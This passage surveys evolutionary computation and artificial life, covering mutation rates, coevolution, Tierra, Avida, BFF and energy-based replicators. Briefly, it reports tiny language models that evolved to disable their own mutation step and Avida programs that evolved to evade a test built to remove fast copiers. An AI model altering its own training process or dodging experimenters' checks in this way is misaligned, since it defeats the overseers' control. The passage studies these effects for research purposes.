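In direct contests, Clune and colleagues matched organisms with the best mutation rate against organisms that were identical except that they never mutated. The non-mutators won all 50 contests, each in fewer than 40 generations. At 4.6 mutations per genome, only about one copy in a hundred is exact, and most mutations that have any effect are harmful. The non-mutators avoided this harm, and although they could never improve, their rivals died out before beneficial mutations could save them.

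Avida's organisms copy themselves, so these results come from endogenous fitness. But the researchers found the same pattern in a simpler version where the organisms did not copy themselves and a formula scored each one by how many of the ten letters in its genome were A or B. The evolved mutation rates were close to the best value when small steps led steadily to better genomes, but were far below it when a wide valley of low-scoring genomes separated a good genome from a better one.

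A lineage needs several mutations at once to cross such a valley, and a lineage that mutates less can displace it before they occur. When all organisms started on the near side, a type with a quarter of the best mutation rate took over in 24 of 250 contests. When one organism with the best rate started on the far side, the lower-rate type never took over.

Clune and colleagues think this explains why self-adaptive mutation rates worked on simple test problems but disappointed engineers on harder ones, where a high fixed rate often does better. Population-based training can lose high learning rates in the same way, because selection acts on immediate results.

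### Evolution strategies and tolerance of noise

An evolution strategy also favours parameters that still score well after random changes, because it improves the average score of randomly altered copies. Suppose a model has one parameter, and the program tests copies 0.1 above and below it. On a sharp peak, the score is 10 at the top but only 2 at a distance of 0.1. On a broad hill, it is 7 at the top and 6 at that distance. The copies average 2 on the peak and 6 on the hill, so the strategy does better on the hill, even though the highest single score is on the peak.

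*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example using a doughnut-shaped landscape. If the noise is large enough, the parameters θ settle in the hole, where the score is lowest, because the noisy copies around θ land on the high-scoring ring.

They also compared neural networks that made a simulated humanoid walk about equally well. They added random noise to each network's weights 1,000 times and measured how much of its performance remained. Networks from the evolution strategy withstood the noise significantly better than networks from a genetic algorithm or from TRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that follows gradients. The genetic algorithm's networks did worse than the evolution strategy's even when their noise was about a ninth as large, which matched the mutations they had experienced during evolution.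 They were also less robust than the TRPO networks, although TRPO does not perturb weights at random. Mutating the offspring is therefore not enough to produce robust networks.

In an evolution strategy, tolerance of noise is part of what the method maximizes. The designer may not have intended this, but it follows from the score and the chosen noise, so the trait is more like the speed of Sims's falling creatures than like bloat. In a genetic algorithm, by contrast, a robust parent can leave more working descendants than a fragile one with the same score. Lehman and colleagues describe this as a second-order effect that appears when mutation rates are high and the algorithm does not preserve its best individuals unchanged.

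### Natural selection inside artificial selection

With bloat and with inherited mutation rates, a genome's number of working descendants depends on how many times it is copied and what share of the copies still work. The designer's score and selection rule determine the number of copies, while the genome's own make-up affects the share that work. If two programs have equal scores but one produces a larger share of working copies, and its offspring inherit that advantage, it spreads. This meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection even though nobody ranked the programs by length or mutation rate, so it can reasonably be called natural selection inside artificial selection.

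Bloat, the buildup of useless code, depends heavily on the designer's score. Useless code helps a program by protecting its copies from damage, which matters only because damaged copies score badly and leave no descendants. Banzhaf and Bakurov cite work by Walter Tackett, who found that bloat does not occur when selection ignores the score. The designer also wrote the copying procedure, and can remove the advantage of useless code by changing how mutation works.

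A table in Altenberg's *Emergent Phenomena in Genetic Programming* (1994) makes much the same distinction. It classifies selection as specified in genetic programming and classical genetic algorithms, and as emergent only in artificial life and in life itself. But it classifies the genetics and representation of genetic programming as partly emergent. In *The Evolution of Evolvability in Genetic Programming* (1994), Altenberg argues that blocks of code inside the programs become a new level of replicator, because blocks multiply if they are more likely to raise a program's score when added to it. They are replicators only in a loose sense, since the software copies them.

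In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) kept a score but let the candidates control how they were copied. Each candidate was a tiny language model with 10,761 weights. It wrote a program that copied those weights with random changes, and a controller for a simulated agent that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The controller's performance determined how often a working model became a parent. In 12 of the populations that started with the highest mutation rate, nearly every working model came to add two characters that turned the mutation instruction into a comment, so the models copied themselves exactly from then on.

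Becoming a non-mutator did not improve the controller. The trait spread because non-mutators had no children with lethal mutations, and it ended adaptation in those populations. Hintze then gave a score of zero to every child identical to its parent, and all 80 populations under that rule died out.

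## Scores that depend on opponents

In competitive coevolution, candidates earn their scores by playing against each other or against a second population that is also evolving. The designer writes the rules of the game and the selection rule, but which candidates win depends on the other candidates in the population, so fitness is partly endogenous. The software still controls the copying, whereas Hintze's language models gained some control over how they were copied but were scored on a fixed task.

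### Hawks and doves

A standard biological example of frequency-dependent fitness is the Hawk-Dove game. Animals meet in random pairs over a prize worth 2. Hawks fight for it, while doves only threaten and retreat if attacked. Two doves get 1 each on average. A hawk that meets a dove gets 2 and the dove gets 0. When two hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury that costs 4, so they average −1 each. If a share *x* of the population are hawks, the expected payoffs are:

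- Hawk: *f*ₕ = −1 × *x* + 2 × (1 − *x*) = 2 − 3*x*
- Dove: *f*ₔ = 0 × *x* + 1 × (1 − *x*) = 1 − *x*

The replicator equation describes how the share *x*ᵢ of any type *i* changes when individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

Here *f*ᵢ is the type's payoff and *f̄* is the population's average payoff, so a type spreads while its payoff is above average. If the payoffs are constant, as when a program scores each candidate alone on a fixed task, the type with the highest payoff takes over. Fitness is frequency-dependent if *f*ᵢ changes with the shares of the types. In the Hawk-Dove game, the share of hawks, *x*, follows d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − 2*x*). It grows when fewer than half the animals are hawks and shrinks when more than half are, so the population settles at half hawks.

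At that point both types earn 0.5 and no animal could do better by switching, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Every animal would earn 1 in a population of only doves, but selection does not maximize the average score here, because a hawk among doves gains at their expense.

A genetic algorithm with proportionate selection reaches the same hawk share. It first has to add a constant to the payoffs, because a candidate can't have a negative number of offspring. If the constant is 1, a hawk share of 0.4 rises to 0.43, then to 0.45, and continues towards one half.

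Suppose the designer instead keeps the top-scoring half and gives the survivors equal chances to reproduce. In a large population where each animal's score is its expected payoff, all hawks have the same score as each other, and so do all doves.

| Hawk share | Hawk's score | Dove's score | Survivors, as shares of the old population | Next hawk share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 hawks, 0.1 doves | 0.8 |
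| 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 hawks, 0.2 doves | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 hawks, 0.4 doves | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 hawks, 0.3 doves | 0.4 |

The population returns to 0.4 after four generations and repeats the cycle. The rarer type always scores higher, so all its members survive and its share doubles. From 0.2 or 0.8, this brings the population closer to one half, but from 0.4 or 0.6 it overshoots. Small differences between two populations also double each generation. A population that starts at 0.401 instead of 0.4 is at 0.656 after eight generations, when the other is back at 0.4.

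The way the program measures scores also matters. Suppose each animal meets only one random opponent and its score is the average payoff for that pairing, so that two hawks who meet both score −1. A hawk share of 0.4 then moves to 0.48 and eventually settles at one half. The replicator equation also settles at one half, but this agreement is a coincidence. If an injury reduced the payoff by 8 instead of 4, hawks and doves would do equally well when a quarter of the animals were hawks, yet the population would still settle at one half. This is because keeping the top half uses only the order of the scores, which the larger injury would not change.

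Ficici, Melnik and Pollack (2005), in *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution*, studied this problem in general. They took simple games in which the replicator equation leads to a stable mix of types, and replaced proportionate selection with other common rules, including truncation, tournaments and ranking. Of these alternatives, only Boltzmann selection, which weights candidates by an exponential function of their scores, led populations to the mix, and only when selection was weak enough. Under the other rules, populations never reached it, and instead cycled, behaved chaotically or settled at points with no justification in game theory.

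This is a problem for engineers who use coevolution to find the equilibrium of a game, and for scientists who use it to model nature. *Punctuated Equilibrium Due to Epistasis*, an account of evolution simulated on a parallel computer, describes selection by truncation, by tournaments of two, and by a rule that gives each type its own probability of survival. Only the last matches the models population biologists usually use, although the tournaments seemed to produce better results than truncation. A cycle in a simulation may therefore come from the selection rule and have no counterpart in the animals being simulated.

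### Test cases that evolve

Engineers sometimes want a population to keep changing. In *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, Hillis (1990) used evolving opponents to improve the search for sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps that each compare the numbers in two given positions and swap them if they are out of order. The aim is to sort any input in as few steps as possible. For 16 numbers, the record had fallen from 65 steps in 1962 to 60 in 1969, and nobody had improved on it since.

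Hillis evolved 65,536 sorting networks on a grid, where each mated with others nearby. He started them all with the 32 steps that begin most of the best networks known. The program scored each network by the share of test inputs it sorted correctly, and only the better half could reproduce. The best network evolved this way had 65 steps. Populations tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, as one or a few imperfect designs spread across the grid. Most of the tests also became useless, because nearly every network passed them.

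He then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test inputs, and its score was the number of them that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. The parasites evolved by the same procedure as the networks. If an imperfect design became common, parasites that exposed its flaw spread and the design lost its advantage, which is a form of frequency dependence. Hillis describes "successive waves of epidemic and immunity", and the populations did not get stuck even after tens of thousands of generations. The best network had 61 steps, one more than the record.

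Part of the improvement came from testing that took less computation. A complete test of a 16-number network takes 65,536 inputs, but a few difficult ones were enough to distinguish the networks in each generation, so the program could run for longer. Hillis did not separate this benefit from that of keeping the population diverse.

Evolving opponents can also stop selection. If the parasites become so good that every network fails every test, all networks have the same score and the program has no basis for choosing among them. Researchers call this disengagement. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) addressed it by making the parasites less virulent, no longer rewarding them for defeating their opponents as completely as possible. This helped in a simple model, and results with sorting networks suggested that it could also help with practical problems.

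### Sims's contest for a block

In Sims's contest, two simulated creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to gain control of it. The first creature scored 1 + (*d*₂ − *d*₁)/(*d*₁ + *d*₂), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ were the first and second creatures' final distances from the cube. If the first finished at distance 1 and the second at distance 3, the first scored 1.5 and the second scored 0.5. A creature could raise its score by approaching the cube or by keeping its opponent away. If both touched the cube, the one that surrounded it more won.

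Sims also tried to rule out uninteresting solutions. For example, he made tall creatures start farther back to discourage them from simply toppling onto the cube.

A typical population had 300 creatures. The top fifth survived, and their offspring filled the remaining places, with each parent producing offspring in proportion to its score. Most runs had two species, which bred separately and competed only against each other. Sims tried several ways of pairing opponents and got what he judged the most interesting results when every creature faced the other species' best creature from the previous generation.

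Some creatures reached the cube by crawling or rolling, and a few evolved legs. Others pushed the opponent away, covered the cube, or moved it and followed it. In some runs the lead changed many times as each species evolved counters to the other's strategy. In others, one species found a good strategy early and its rival never caught up. When Sims later matched the best creatures from many runs against each other, the winner was a two-armed creature that knocked the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. Species adapted to their opponents over generations, but most individual creatures behaved in much the same way whatever their opponent did.

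Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, counts these arms races among the most impressive results of virtual evolution. He credits the simulated physics, which let the creatures affect each other in many ways that nobody had to program individually. The score depended only on the cube, but the creatures had solid bodies and could win it by blocking, shoving or pinning their opponents.

### Measuring progress without a fixed opponent

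In Sims's contest, the two scores always average 1, so the average score of the two species can't show whether the creatures are improving. One species' score may rise only because the other species has become worse.

Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, reimplemented the contest and distinguished local, historical and global progress. A population makes local progress if it gets better against its current opponents, historical progress if it also gets better against earlier ones, and global progress if it gets better against opponents in general. In rock-paper-scissors, a population can change from rock to paper to scissors and back, beating its latest opponents at every step without getting any better at the game.

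One remedy is to keep some opponents out of the evolution. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) models a population of language-model agents that compete in pairs. New agents are formed by merging the prompts of old ones, and each agent's rank among its current rivals affects whether the program removes it. A separate panel of opponents, fixed at the start, is used to measure whether the agents are really improving. Results against the panel do not affect survival, so the agents do not evolve to beat it.

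Designers can also choose opponents in ways that discourage cycles. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several methods for learning agents. In fictitious self-play, an agent meets past versions of its opponent with equal probability. Policy-space response oracles calculate an equilibrium mix of past versions and draw opponents from it. League training adds agents whose job is to find weaknesses in the others. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) has language models write programs that play games. It keeps a pool of strong past programs and adds a new program when that program wins 60% of its matches against the pool. In all of these methods, the population supplies the opponents, but the designer decides which ones an agent will meet.

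### Evolved rewards in Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind used population-based training to teach 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Each agent's teammates and opponents were also learning. Two teams of two tried to take each other's flag and carry it home, on maps that changed from match to match. The team with more captures after five minutes won.

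A match involved thousands of actions but had only one result, which was too little information for ordinary reinforcement learning. Agents that trained against copies of themselves using only match results learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent to send them back to base. Reinforcement learning adjusted an agent's behaviour to increase these rewards, while selection favoured agents whose teams won.

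The program periodically compared each agent with another. It used Elo ratings, a chess rating system, to estimate the chance that a team made up only of the first agent would beat a team made up only of the second. It added teammates' ratings together, so an agent rated 100 points higher than another had an estimated 76% chance of winning. If the first agent's chance was below the stated threshold of 70%, it copied the second agent's network, internal rewards and settings. Each copied reward then had a 5% chance of being raised or lowered by 20%. The new agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

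Early in training, the agents had a large internal reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for opponents' captures doubled. The agents often followed a teammate midway through training but mostly stopped doing so later, and they defended their home base more towards the end.

The trained agents won more often than human players on maps that neither had seen before. On average, a pair of humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, two professional game testers could beat the agents consistently by learning and avoiding the agents' usual routes. On changing maps, the testers won only 25% of games. The agents reacted faster than people, but this does not fully explain their success. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, report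 that strong human players won only 21% of games against agents trained with a delay of about a quarter of a second.

Control was divided as follows.

| Layer | Set by the researchers | Determined by the population |
|---|---|---|
| Game | The rules, the maps and what counts as a win | Nothing |
| Other players | A preference for matches between agents of similar skill | How those agents played |
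| Internal rewards | The list of events and the size of mutations | Which rewards spread |
| Behaviour | The learning method and the network's design | Which tactics worked and were learned |
| Copying | The comparison, the threshold and the overwriting | Which agents had higher ratings |

The internal rewards most resemble a product of natural evolution. An animal that enjoys sweet food does not need to know that sugar helped its ancestors reproduce, and an agent with an internal reward for tagging did not need to model how tagging affected the result. But selection favoured such rewards only because DeepMind had made copying depend on winning.

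An Elo rating gives each agent a single number, so it cannot represent a rock-paper-scissors relationship. An agent could therefore be overwritten by a rival it reliably beat, if that rival had a higher rating because it did better against everyone else.

### Language models that set each other problems

According to Jaderberg and colleagues, ideas from this work went into AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) adapted AlphaStar's way of choosing opponents to language models. Its main population had four "teachers", which wrote programming problems, and four "students", which tried to solve them. All eight shared one frozen 7-billion-parameter model, and each had its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights.

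A program checked each answer by running code. Students earned a reward for correct answers, while a teacher's reward was the share of its student's attempts that failed. If a student solved a problem in two of eight attempts, the teacher earned 0.75. If all eight attempts failed, the teacher earned nothing, so teachers could not gain from impossible problems. Every ten training steps, mutated or recombined copies of higher-rated members replaced the lowest-rated quarter of each group.

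For comparison, the researchers trained a single model to both write and solve problems. It ended up writing problems it could solve almost every time, which left it little to learn. In the population, the students' success rate repeatedly fell as the teachers found harder problems and rose as the students caught up. The final adapters averaged 27.0% on LiveCodeBench, a test based on programming contests, compared with 17.3% for the single model. They averaged 69.8% on the mathematics test MATH-500, compared with 59.4%, although the training included no mathematics problems. However, the single model had the same computing budget as one adapter, so the population as a whole used more computation.

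The teachers had more influence over the task than Sims's creatures did, because they wrote the problems the students had to solve. But the researchers chose the types of problem, the method for checking answers and the reward formula, and their program did all the copying.

### Whether coevolution is natural selection

Ray classed Sims's contest as partial natural selection because a creature's success depended on its opponents. Channon and Damper argue more broadly that artificial selection can select only for what the designer specified, so anything else that emerges must be due to natural selection. They point out that most coevolutionary systems still use fitness functions, and do not conclude that coevolution has done away with artificial selection.

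By their argument, a creature that covers the cube to keep its opponent away is partly a product of natural selection, because Sims did not ask for that behaviour. But an unexpected strategy is not evidence of natural selection, because a score specifies a result and leaves open how to achieve it. Sims did not ask his walking creatures to fall over either, and they evolved to do so under a fixed score for speed, without opponents.

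Coevolution makes the score depend on the population, as success often does in nature, but the designer's selection rule still determines how scores translate into offspring. In the Hawk-Dove example, payoffs and offspring were separate quantities that the program connected, so the designer could send the same animals into a cycle by changing the selection rule, and could even have bred from the losers. If the prize were food that the animals turned directly into young, the experimenter could do this only by changing the animals or their world.

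The separation also removes some of the consequences of winning and losing. Sims kept the number of creatures in each species constant, so a species that lost every contest could not die out. Hillis's parasites could defeat every network without running out of hosts, because the software refilled both populations each generation. Designers therefore had to restrain the winners, by making parasites less virulent or by giving teachers no reward for posing impossible problems. In Tierra, by contrast, parasites needed their hosts' code to reproduce, and Channon and Damper note that this dependence alone kept the parasites from displacing their hosts.

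## Self-replicating programs that compete for memory and processor time

In Tierra, programs reproduce only when some program's code does the copying. Ray (1991) explained this design in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, arguing that if the software copies the candidates, the experimenter must also decide in advance how to select them, and that such selection "can never be as creative as natural selection". A program that copies itself can reproduce without a score, as long as it has memory to hold the copy and processor time to make it.

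### How a Tierran program reproduces

Ray wrote the first program by hand and put one copy of it into a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. This ancestor is 80 instructions long. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes how it reproduces:

1. It finds its own beginning and end, each of which carries a pattern of four instructions that do nothing, such as 1111 for the beginning.
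2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and asks the operating system for a free block of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copying procedure, which copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction. The copy gets a processor of its own, the parent loses the right to write in the copy's memory, and the parent returns to step 2 to make another.

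The patterns also serve as addresses. In ordinary machine code, a jump specifies a memory location by number, and almost any mutation to that number breaks the program. A Tierran jump specifies a pattern, and the system searches outwards for the nearest place that matches it. Programs can write only in their own memory but can read and run any code, so a search may end inside a neighbouring program.

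The system introduces variation by flipping random bits in memory, miscopying about one instruction in every 1,000 to 2,500, and occasionally executing an instruction slightly incorrectly. When the memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and programs that cause errors move up, so they tend to be removed sooner.

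In Taylor's terms, copying in Tierra is partly intrinsic. A program contains the code that measures it, requests memory and runs the copying loop, and mutations can change any of this code. They can't change the processors, memory protection, errors or reaper, which Ray's operating system supplies.

The operating system also allocates processor time, and Ray could set how a program's share depended on its length. If every program gets the same share, the shortest replicator that evolved, which needs 146 steps to copy itself, reproduces 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor, which needs 839. If shares are proportional to length, it reproduces only about 1.6 times as fast. This setting therefore determined how strongly selection favored short programs, even though Ray never scored a program for being short.

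### Parasites, hosts and cheats

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions. One type arose when a single bit flip changed the pattern that marks the copying procedure, 1100, to the one that marks the end of the program, 1110. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and its offspring lacked the copying procedure. When such an offspring called the procedure, the search found a neighbour's instead.

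In a world that favours short programs, this parasite outcompetes its hosts while they are common. When hosts become scarce, its searches fail. Each failure counts as an error and moves the parasite towards the top of the reaper's queue, so the parasites die off and the hosts recover. The cycle results partly from the parasite's dependence on its hosts and partly from Ray's rule about errors.

Some hosts of 79 instructions evolved resistance, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved a way around it. Hyperparasites evolved next and exploited the parasites that ran their code. A hyperparasite recalculates its address and length after every copy. When a parasite's processor runs this code, it picks up those values and copies the hyperparasite from then on. Hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct. Their descendants included programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only next to others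 of their kind, because each relied on its neighbour to pass a jump along. Cheats of 27 instructions later settled between these neighbours and captured the jumps.

Parasites also kept other types alive. Ray started a community with 20 sizes of host and switched off mutation. After 30 million instructions, only the 8 smallest sizes remained. When he started the same community with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

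Evolution also made copying more efficient. One lineage copied three instructions instead of one on each pass through its loop, a technique programmers call loop unrolling.

These runs did not keep producing new forms. Under selection for small size, programs in each run stopped shrinking at a minimum length, which was 22 instructions in the best case and 27 or 30 in others. When processor time was proportional to length, programs of about 80 instructions dominated for hundreds of millions of instructions or longer. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then abruptly replaced them, and Ray never saw a community leave that range. According to Taylor, every run eventually reached a point where new variants made no difference to reproduction.

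### Were the results built into the ancestor?

Channon and Damper argue that Tierra's ecology is less impressive than it looks. Working from an outline of the ancestor's code, they derive the main results from two single-bit changes. The first produces the parasite. The second changes 1011 to 1111 in the jump that ends the copying procedure, which sends the program back to measure itself. A parasite that uses this altered code copies itself once and copies the host from then on, so this change produces both immunity and hyperparasitism.

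They conclude that random search found these forms because the patterns were only four bits long, and that larger programs would not evolve so easily because they would need longer patterns. They are also unimpressed by the gains in efficiency, because the unrolled loop repeats neighbouring code and the shortest replicator differs from the ancestor by deletions and six mutations, three of them unnecessary.

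The first flip is not disputed, since Ray reported it himself, but the second is less certain. As outlined, the altered jump would also skip the step that separates the child from its parent, so a working hyperparasite may need at least one more change. The hyperparasite Ray describes differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions, though many of those differences may not have mattered.

Even if both flips work, that shows only that the new forms were easy to reach. Parasites spread because they were short and had hosts nearby, and Ray had written no rule that rewarded parasitism. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that Tierra was inventive, but not the claim that its programs evolved by natural selection.

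### Avida pays for chosen tasks with processor time

Avida, which Clune and colleagues used to test mutation rates, was built in 1993 by Ofria, Brown and Adami. They modeled it on Tierra, but an experimenter can reward Avida's programs with processor time for performing chosen tasks. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how a complex ability can evolve from simpler ones.

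The world had 3,600 cells with one program in each. Each offspring replaced the program in a randomly chosen cell, either its parent's or one of the eight around it. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 were needed for efficient copying and the rest did nothing.

A program could earn extra processor time by reading two 32-bit strings and outputting the correct result of a logical operation. Nine operations were rewarded. The easiest multiplied the program's processor time by 2, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs a 1 wherever the two strings agree and a 0 elsewhere. Because the rewards multiply, a program that performed all nine operations received about 33.6 million times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none.

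A program's expected rate of reproduction was the product of its rewards and its copying efficiency. In one population, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed an operation that had multiplied the program's processor time by 4. The net effect was still an eightfold increase in processor time. The experimenters did not choose which programs to copy, but they set the reward for each operation.

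EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine operations earned rewards. It evolved in 124 of 360 populations when one or two of the simpler operations earned nothing, so no particular simpler operation was essential. When only EQU earned a reward, it did not evolve in any of 50 populations, although these tested more genotypes on average than the populations with all nine rewards.

EQU often evolved indirectly. In the population that the researchers studied most closely, it appeared after 111 steps of genetic change. It depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, 22 of which were also used in simpler operations. The mutation just before EQU appeared had cut fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared.

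Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler operations. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps of this kind. This successfully defends Darwin's account of complex organs, but it doesn't show that self-copying programs will develop logic without rewards for it. As Taylor notes, the researchers engineered the drive towards complexity through the nine rewards. Toffoli's problem of the camera also arises here, but in a milder form, because the experimenters had to reward intermediate abilities but did not have to know which of them a lineage would use or in what order.

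### Replicators from random code

Ray, Lenski and their colleagues began with a program that could already copy itself, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with random bytes. Its main system, BFF, is based on a minimal programming language. It holds 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, and only ten of the 256 possible byte values are working instructions.

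In each round, or epoch, the system pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as one program, and then separates the halves. While running, the code can rewrite itself and its partner. The system never scores, adds or removes programs, so a replicator spreads only by overwriting its partners.

The researchers detected when replicators had taken over by measuring how well the whole population compressed, since many copies of one program compress much better than random code. Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. The frequency stayed about the same when the researchers switched off random mutation, and rose to about 50% when they also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance to remove any further randomness.

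They also tested whether the starting populations already contained replicators by chance. Replicators took over within the first 128 epochs in only 3 of 1,000 runs. When they planted one hand-written replicator in a random population, it took over in 22% of runs of that length. These figures suggest that at most about 14 of the 1,000 starting populations contained a replicator, far too few to explain a 40% success rate.

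The result did not hold for every language. In a version of Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, almost every run had a takeover within 1,000 epochs, but no takeovers occurred in SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction. The shortest replicator the researchers could write in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes. A variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator had no takeovers either. Replicators planted in SUBLEQ and the variant did spread, so the obstacle was producing the first one.

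Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same Google team, revised this conclusion in *BFF*. They built a detector that tests whether an individual program can copy itself repeatedly next to random partners, which let them separate a replicator's first appearance from its spread. They then compared the interacting population with a search that only generates random programs.

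| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interacting population | 5,000,000 |
| Random, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random, in the proportions that interacting programs write | 1,700,000 |
| Random, half of the bytes working instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the working instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because programs are 64 bytes long, and a replicator has to read and write at positions exactly 64 bytes apart. The last search therefore uses some knowledge of what a replicator needs, but adding more working instructions takes little insight and already does about eleven times better than the interacting population. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza had earlier found self-replicating Lisp programs by random search.

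Knierim and colleagues also blocked interactions that combined too many previously separate pieces of code. Replicators still appeared, but they could not take over. Interaction is therefore an ordinary way to find a first replicator in BFF, but natural selection there requires it, because a replicator can multiply only by overwriting other programs.

### Computing, stealing and copying on one budget

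BFF programs need no energy to run code, but in *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) made every instruction consume energy. They started with 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes each, in a slightly extended version of the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. Each program received 24 units of energy per epoch and could store up to 255.

The system joined two programs into a 64-byte loop and gave each its own processor. Each instruction used one unit of energy, and a program's chance of running the next instruction equaled its share of the pair's energy. A program with 150 units whose partner had 50 would have a 75% chance of running next. A program could reproduce only by overwriting its partner's half of the loop.

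One added instruction let a program steal energy from its partner but wasted a fifth of it, so a program that took 16 units gained 12.8. Stealing benefited a program in the short term whatever its partner did, but two programs that stole from each other soon depleted the energy both needed for copying.

Replicators emerged from the random bytes, and stealing remained rare even when the system chose partners at random and programs had no memory of earlier meetings. The researchers call this cooperation, but they mean only that a program does not destroy energy by stealing. A "cooperator" still erases its partner's code.

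Their explanation is that thieves starve before they finish copying. Suppose that copying takes *L* instructions, that each program starts with *ε* units, and that a thief takes an average of *δ* units per instruction and keeps a fraction *α*. Each instruction then costs the pair 1 + (1 − *α*)*δ* units, so the thief runs out of energy if

2*ε* < *L*(1 + (1 − *α*)*δ*)

The shortest replicator the researchers could write by hand needed 11 bytes. With *L* = 11, *ε* = 24 and *α* = 0.8, starvation sets in when *δ* exceeds about 16.8. In a test without mutation, they planted replicators and the stealing instruction in random populations. Thieves stayed below 20%, and stealing fell sharply when the amount per theft rose from 16 to 32, as the formula predicts.

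A broader test showed that starvation can't be the whole explanation. The researchers varied the efficiency of stealing from 25% to 95% and the amount from 4 to 64 units, and made the instruction easier to evolve. The average share of thieves stayed between 17% and 21% at every efficiency. It was 7.5% when a theft took 24 units but 30% when it took 64, even though starvation should have been worst at 64.

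Jha and colleagues think that the timing of reproduction also matters, and they tested this in a simpler model with fixed strategies. If agents' energy after an encounter determines who overwrites whom, thieves take over, because they can use the stolen energy immediately. If their energy before the encounter determines this, cooperators take over, even though the payoffs are the same. When agents inherited their timing rule along with their strategy, cooperation won in two of three versions of the game and survived in the third. In Lichocki's experiments, the programmer's selection rule determined whether cooperation could spread. In this model the equivalent rule could evolve, although the researchers had written its three variants.

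Another control varied which program ran first. The researchers added an instruction for sharing energy and compared a random choice with a rule that favoured the program with more energy. Programs stole or shared much more under that rule, which indicates that selection acts on these behaviours through energy. But in one setting, stealing spread through much of the population, so a shared energy budget does not always keep stealing in check.

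The researchers could also reward programs for completing tasks, as in Avida. They gave energy to programs that added two numbers, either alone or in a joint task that benefited both partners. Programs solved more problems when free energy was scarce. They came to favour the joint task, although a program could get more energy by working alone while its partner did the joint task.

### What the experimenter still sets

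The programs that Jha and colleagues studied were not designed by hand, but their world was, despite the claim that "Nothing in our substrate is designed by hand". The researchers tried five levels of energy supply and chose 24 units because programs starved when there was too little energy and had no need for social behaviour when there was too much.

| | Tierra | Avida | BFF | Z80 programs with energy |
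|---|---|---|---|---|
| First replicator | Written by hand | Written by hand | Arises from random code | Arises from random code |
| How space becomes free | The reaper removes old and faulty programs | A newborn replaces a neighbour | A program overwrites its partner | A program overwrites its partner |
| Source of running time | Shares that depend on length | Length multiplied by task rewards | A fixed limit per encounter | Energy from the experimenter or from a partner |

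In all four systems, a mutation can raise a program's reproductive success by changing how it copies itself or uses its neighbours, without raising any score. Programs can therefore also adapt to the experimenter's controls, as when Avida programs evolved to evade a test meant to remove those that copied themselves faster. Self-copying does not, however, let programs change the supply of energy or the reward for a task. In Avida, these rewards are large enough to direct most of what evolves, so the experimenter still largely decides which abilities are favoured, even though the programs copy themselves.

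Self-copying does not guarantee new ways to interact, either. Taylor points out that Tierran programs can search for, read and run a neighbour's code, which makes parasitism possible but rules out many other relationships. He also reports an argument, which he attributes to Miconi among others, that the programmer must always design some part of reproduction in advance. Taylor thinks that how much the programmer must design depends on how the world represents the boundary between an organism and its environment. In Tierra, that boundary is a block of protected memory that only the operating system can grant. In BFF, a program has no protection and keeps its place only until a partner overwrites it.

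## Virtual ecologies where survival and mating determine fitness

In Tierra, programs copy themselves using their own code. In other artificial-life worlds, agents with simulated bodies feed, fight and mate, and the simulator writes each child's genome. The agents' behaviour still determines when the simulator makes a copy and whose genes it uses. In Taylor's terms, reproduction with variation is mostly extrinsic in such worlds, but evaluation is mostly intrinsic.

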